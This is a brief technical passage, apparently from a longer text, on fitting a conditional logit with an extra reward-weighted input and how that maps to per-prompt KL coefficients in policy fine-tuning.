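A developer can fit this by adding r(y)·log(k − 1) to the conditional logit as a third input. The log score stays concave because the model is still linear in its coefficients. The same approach could let b depend on the subject of a question, the length of a reply or the policy's uncertainty. With the policy weight fixed at 1 and b positive, varying b is equivalent to using a separate KL coefficient, λ = 1/b, for each prompt. By the earlier rule for estimation error, an extra input fitted on 200 labeled questions has to improve the log score by more than 0.0025 per question to be worth including.
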